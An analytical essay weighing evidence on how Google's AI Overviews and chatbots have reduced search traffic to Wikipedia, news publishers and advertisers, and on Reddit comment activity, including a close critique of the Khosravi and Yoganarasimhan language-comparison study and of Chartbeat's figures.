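Wikipedia's traffic varies with the school calendar, the news and the day of the week, according to Observer's *At 25, Wikipedia Navigates a Quarter-Life Crisis in the Age of A.I* (2026). Publishers can also lose visits when Google lowers their ranking or a social network stops promoting links to news. Chatbots replace some Google searches. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that adopting chatbots reduces the number of searches by roughly 20%, with smaller websites losing the most visits.

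Many of the losses also began before AI summaries launched, so summaries can't fully explain them. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024, 25 months into that period. According to Similarweb data in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, 36 of the 50 largest information sites lost visits between March 2022 and March 2025.

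### Comparing Wikipedia's language editions

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to separate the effect of AI Overviews from these other causes by comparing Wikipedia articles on the same subjects in different languages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. Google made AI Overviews a default in the US in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the US, so if summaries reduce visits, English pages should have lost visits relative to the German and French ones.

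The current version of the paper covers December 2023 to December 2024: five months before the US launch and eight from May onwards. It matches 499,927 articles in English and German, and 530,873 in English and French.

A smaller comparison with Japanese pages shows how the calculation works. The average English article in it got 5,836 search visits a month before May 2024 and 4,947 from May to July, so visits changed by a factor of 0.848. The Japanese versions went from 926 to 941, a factor of 1.015. Then

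0.848 ÷ 1.015 ≈ 0.835

and the English pages got about 16.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the Japanese ones.

For German and French, the researchers fitted a model that makes the same kind of comparison across all the articles and months:

expected visits = exp(*a* + *m* + *βD*)

Here *a* is a constant for each article in each language, which allows for some pages being more popular than others. The month effect *m* is the same for both languages, and *D* is 1 for English pages from May 2024 and 0 otherwise. Compared with German pages, the estimate of *β* was −0.0561, which means English pages lost 5.45% of their search visits (e^(−0.0561) ≈ 0.945). Compared with French pages, *β* was −0.0494, a loss of 4.82%. The published standard errors give 95% ranges of about 3% to 8% for the German comparison and 2% to 7% for the French one.

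The average of the two estimates implies about 100 million fewer visits a month, or 1.2 billion a year if the loss continued at that rate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site with Wikipedia's traffic and ordinary advertising would lose $10.8 million to $37.1 million a year. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so this range only illustrates the scale of the loss.

### The assumption of parallel trends

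These estimates are right only if, without summaries, visits to English pages would have changed by the same percentage as visits to the German or French pages. Nobody can observe this, so the researchers checked whether visits in the different languages had risen and fallen together before May.

They found no significant drift between English and either language from December to April. But five months of data can't rule out much. Against German, the estimated drift was −0.14% a month with a standard error of 0.35, so a drift of −0.8% a month would still be within the 95% range. The middles of the two periods are 6.5 months apart, and

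6.5 × 0.8% ≈ 5%

which is nearly the whole estimated effect.

A month-by-month comparison showed some significant differences before May. The differences from German pages went up and down, but English pages had been gaining relative to French ones, which suggests the 4.82% estimate is too low. When the researchers extended that earlier trend into the rest of 2024, the shortfall against French pages grew to about 11%, while the shortfall against German pages stayed at about 5%.

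They also tested a false launch date for AI Overviews in March, using only data from before May, and found no significant effect. Wikimedia leaves out very small counts, so the main analysis filled in 10 visits for a missing English count after the launch and 0 for a missing German or French one, which makes a loss harder to detect. Swapping the two values changed the results by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

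Perhaps the most demanding check tested how badly the assumption could fail before the result disappeared. A fall remains statistically detectable if the gap between the English and German trends shifted each month by no more than 40% of its largest monthly shift before May. For French, the limit is 35%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this robust, since such shifts could add up over eight months. If each month's shift could be as large as the largest one before May, the data would no longer show a fall.

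None of these checks fully accounts for seasonal differences. The period before the launch runs from December to April, and the period after it from May to December. If English speakers normally look up fewer encyclopedia articles in summer than Germans do, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of AI Overviews. The sample begins too late to include summer 2023, which could reveal such a pattern. One-off events could also distort the comparison. In summer 2024, Germany hosted the European football championship and France hosted the Olympics, which could have sent more German and French readers to related pages and made English traffic look worse by comparison. The American election could have had the opposite effect.

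### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

Versions of the paper up to April 2026 reported a decline of about 15%, measured in daily page views from all sources instead of search visits. They compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The study period ended on 14 August 2024, the day before Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries.

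Much of that 15% came from subtracting views instead of comparing percentages. The average English article went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. Averaging the published figures for the other languages gives a fall from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21. The difference is 221 views, or 15% of the English starting level. But an English article had nearly ten times as many views to lose. In percentages, English articles lost 16.6% and the others 13.5%, so

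1 − (0.834 ÷ 0.865) ≈ 3.5%

The April version also reported this 3.5%, but as a robustness check. Its main estimate assumed that a page with 1,458 views and a page with 153 would lose the same number of views in a slow season, which is hard to believe. The same problem affects that version's results by topic, which ranged from a 7% loss for science and technology to nearly 20% for culture.

The current version of the paper uses percentages throughout. Search visits are a better measure because they leave out people who clicked from one Wikipedia article to another. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* reports that the method changed on 26 August 2026 and that the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

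### Google's objection

Wikimedia's data combines visits from all search engines. Google told the Brazilian outlet UOL Tilt that the analysis therefore can't isolate Google. According to Search Engine Journal, Yoganarasimhan replied that other engines handle only a small share of searches and that the study relies on the timing of Google's launch of AI summaries.

Her reply is convincing on this point because Google has about 90% of the search market. Other engines would have had to lose about half of their visits to English Wikipedia to cause a 5% fall in the total. Microsoft introduced AI answers in Bing in the summer of 2024, but nothing suggests a loss on that scale. If only Google's visits fell, the combined figure slightly understates Google's percentage loss.

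Chatbots are a bigger problem for the study than Bing. OpenAI began giving free ChatGPT users access to GPT-4o in the same week that AI Overviews launched in the US. If English speakers adopted GPT-4o faster than Germans and the French did, the study would count some of the resulting loss of traffic as an effect of AI Overviews.

### Whether 5% fits the experiment's 38%

In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people made 38% fewer clicks to outside sites when a search brought up a summary. The Wikipedia estimate covers all search visits, including those from people who got no summary, so it should be much smaller. A rough formula for the expected fall is

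US share of visits × Google's share of searches × share of searches with a summary × loss per search with a summary

With 40% of visits from the US, 90% of searches on Google and a loss of 38%, a total fall of 5.45% requires

0.0545 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

of the relevant US searches to have had a summary. The French comparison requires 35%.

Those shares look high for 2024. Pew's panelists got summaries for 18% of their searches in spring 2025, and less often for very short ones. Many people reach Wikipedia by searching for just the name of a person, a place or a film. Even the queries that Aral and colleagues ran in autumn 2024, mostly questions, got a summary only 42% of the time. If the true share for searches leading to Wikipedia was 18%, the formula gives a fall of about 2.5%, half the estimate.

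Readers in other countries could close much of the gap. Google expanded AI Overviews to the UK, India and four other countries on 15 August 2024, and to more than 100 countries and territories on 28 October. Suppose countries with AI Overviews provided 40% of English Wikipedia's visits before the August expansion, 60% between the two expansions and 80% after the second. The last two figures are guesses. On average, about 54% of visits from May to December would then have come from places with AI Overviews, counting the first half of May as zero.

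The loss per search may also have been larger for Wikipedia than for the average site. Wikipedia often ranks first, and in the experiment the first ordinary link lost about 48% of its clicks when a summary appeared at the top of the page. The table uses the average of the German and French estimates to show how these two changes affect the share of searches that would need a summary.

| Countries with summaries | Loss of 38% | Loss of 48% |
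| --- | --- | --- |
| US only | 38% | 30% |
| US, then others from August | 28% | 22% |

Summaries that link to Wikipedia send back some of the clicks they take from it. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources cited in Pew's data, according to Fortune (2025). The experiment took place in 2026 on desktop computers, so its participants may have reacted to summaries differently from phone users in 2024.

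The two studies are compatible only if Google summarised searches that lead to Wikipedia somewhat more often than Pew's overall rate suggests, or if the true fall was near the bottom of its range. With a fall of 3%, summaries would have to appear on about 22% of searches in the US alone.

The same formula rules out the comparison with Japanese pages as a measure of what summaries did. From May to July only the US had AI Overviews by default, and

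0.165 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 121%

so a summary on every single search wouldn't have been enough. Something else, perhaps the school year, must have lowered English visits relative to Japanese ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this comparison only as support for the direction of the effect.

### News sites in Chartbeat's figures

Chartbeat sells software that counts visitors for publishers, mostly in news and media. Its data show a much larger fall than the Wikipedia study but have no comparison group. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 websites. Visits from Google search fell 33% worldwide and 38% in the US in the year to November 2025, but were down only 21% worldwide and 22% in the US compared with May 2023.

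Together these figures show that search traffic had risen before it fell. If May 2023 is 100, November 2025 is 79, and November 2024 must have been

79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 118

For the US alone, the same calculation gives 126. So news sites were getting more visits from Google six months after AI Overviews launched in the US than they had a year before the launch. The presidential election also made November 2024 an unusually high starting point. The election can't explain the whole decline, though, because page views from Google search also fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows*.

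Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* reports that Google search traffic fell 40.2% from July 2025 to July 2026, after falling 21.9% the year before. Chartbeat doesn't make clear whether these are falls in page views or in Google's share of them. They are probably falls in page views, because they compound to 53%, while Google's share fell by only about 46%, from 9% to 5%.

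Summaries at the rates seen in the experiment can't easily account for losses this large. Take a site that gets all its search visits from informational searches, and suppose that 53% of those bring up a summary and that each summary costs 40% of the clicks. The site would lose

53% × 40% ≈ 21%

of its search visits compared with a world without summaries. American publishers lost 38% in a single year, starting from a month when summaries were already common. Summaries may cost more visits on phones, which the experiment didn't cover, but Google also tends to hold them back on breaking news.

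Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in Google's phone apps, offers a rough check. People see Discover without searching, so AI Overviews can't directly reduce visits from it. Yet those visits fell 21% worldwide in the year to November 2025. If search visits would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion, the extra loss in search was

1 − (0.67 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 15%

instead of 33%. For the year to July 2026, when visits from Discover fell 34.3%, the extra loss was only 9%. Google changes Discover for its own reasons, so it is a poor comparison group. But its decline does suggest that part of what news sites lost had little to do with summaries.

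Publishers of weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have lost traffic, according to Tobitt, which fits the idea that summaries replace pages giving short factual answers. Over two years, search traffic fell 60% for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for those with more than 100,000. Small sites may publish more of the generic material that a summary can replace. They may also have done worse in Google's rankings, and Chartbeat's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

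### Falling shares and steady totals

In Chartbeat's newest series, the share of North American publishers' page views that came from search engines fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. Five percentage points of that drop came between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. A share can fall because search sends fewer readers or because other sources send more. If total page views stayed the same, page views from search fell by about 43%.

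Total page views across Chartbeat's network fell only slightly, from about 32 billion a month in 2025 to an average of 31.1 billion from January to July 2026, according to ECO's *Google Search cai 40% num ano como fonte de tráfego dos publishers* (2026). Page views from loyal readers, who visit on at least eight days out of 16, stayed almost level at about 15 billion a month, while new readers fell by 14%. Publishers with a regular audience can lose half their search traffic and still have nearly as many page views as before. Their page views may fall later, though, because search is one of the ways people first find a site.

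Chatbots send back very little of what search no longer does. Chartbeat puts their share of traffic at 0.01%.

### Advertisers, Wikipedia as a whole and other series

Other companies' data show smaller declines. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, reported a median fall of 10% in its members' visits from Google over eight weeks in 2025. A few very large losses would hardly affect the median, and eight weeks is a short period for judging a business that depends on the news.

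Digiday's *How AI search has impacted the web traffic of over 50 advertisers* reports an analysis by the marketing group Brainlabs of 54 of its clients, 24 American and 24 British. Brainlabs compared visits before and after September 2025, when, by its account, AI Overviews reached at least 30% of US results pages. Visits from unpaid search results fell 10.5%, from 140.1 million to 125.4 million, and 46 of the 54 clients lost visits. Retailers were among the least affected, which fits how rarely summaries appear in searches for things to buy.

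Digiday mentions no comparison group. The data run from January 2025 to April 2026, so only the later period includes Christmas, which could make the 16 retailers' loss look smaller than it was. Digiday also describes a drop from around 20 million visits a month to less than 15 million. That is a drop of at least 25%, presumably between the beginning and end of the series.

Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human page views across all languages of Wikipedia had fallen about 8% from the same months of 2024. It found this only after improving its detection of bots, some of which had been counted as human readers in Brazil. Marshall Miller, a product director at Wikimedia, blamed generative AI and social media, but told Observer it was hard to attribute the decline to a single factor. The 8% can't be added to the 5% from the language comparison, because it covers a later period and includes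 readers who didn't come from a search engine.

| Source | Sites | Period | Measure | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobitt, from Chartbeat | Over 2,500 publisher sites | Year to November 2025 | Visits from Google search | −33% (US −38%) |
| Search Engine Journal, from Chartbeat | Publishers, number not given | Year to July 2026 | Google search traffic | −40.2% |
| Digital Content Next | Member publishers | Eight weeks in 2025 | Visits from Google, median | −10% |
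| Digiday, from Brainlabs | 54 advertisers | January 2025 to April 2026 | Visits from unpaid search results | −10.5% |
| Search Engine Journal, from Wikimedia | Wikipedia, all languages | 2025 against 2024 | People's page views | −8% |

### More comments on Reddit

AI Overviews may have helped Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't cite them in AI Overviews, so Zhang and colleagues used them as a comparison group. They compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and took 15 August 2024, when Google first expanded AI Overviews abroad, as the start of the effect. After that date, daily comments in general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

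They think this happened because a summary can answer a factual question but can't replace a discussion. Someone who wants to know the capital of France needs only the summary, while someone who wonders what living in Paris is like may follow the link and join in. A language model sorted the communities into those where people mainly looked for facts and those where they mainly shared experiences and opinions. The gain in comments, in absolute numbers, was 2.3 times as large in the second group.

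If summaries were bringing in new commenters, the gap in comments between the general and adult communities should have begun to open in May 2024, when AI Overviews became available to all American users. But the two moved in parallel until August. The American election campaign could also have increased comments in general communities that autumn without affecting the adult ones. More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a decline in the adult communities, where comments fell from 32.3 to 28.8 a day.

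Comments also differ from visits, because most people who reach a discussion through Google can read it without writing anything. Reddit could therefore gain commenters while losing readers, so the result does not directly contradict the losses at Wikipedia, even if summaries caused it.

Any advantage for discussion seems to have shrunk after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. In experience-based communities, the extra gain in comments disappeared and the extra gain in commenters fell by 59%. This may be because people could now ask Google their follow-up questions instead. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has since called visits from search "choppy", according to ZURB's *Reddit's Huffman*.

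### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Responding for Google to reports of falling traffic, Reid claimed in August 2025, without giving exact numbers, that total clicks on organic results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid repeated the claim on a podcast in April 2026. The reports Google gives site owners each cover a single site, so outsiders can't add them up, and they don't show how many visits a site would have had without summaries.

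Her claim could be true even if publishers' losses are as large as Chartbeat reports. Suppose that news sites received 5% of all the clicks Google sent out, which is an invented figure. If they lost a third of them, the total would fall by

5% × 33% ≈ 1.7%

and a small rise elsewhere would make up for it. Stable clicks are also compatible with the experiment, provided that people search more.

To test the claim, outsiders would need Google's monthly totals of searches and outbound clicks from before May 2024 onward, ideally broken down by country and type of site. Reid's comparison starts later, and her post came before the steepest losses in Chartbeat's figures.

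Chartbeat's data for news sites also show no sign of the rise in "quality clicks" that Reid claimed in the same post. Readers who arrive from search still stay longer than others, but their average time on a page fell 12%, from 33.8 to 29.7 seconds, apparently between 2024 and the first half of 2026, ECO reports. The average for all readers fell 9% over the same period, so people seem to be spending less time on news pages however they get there.
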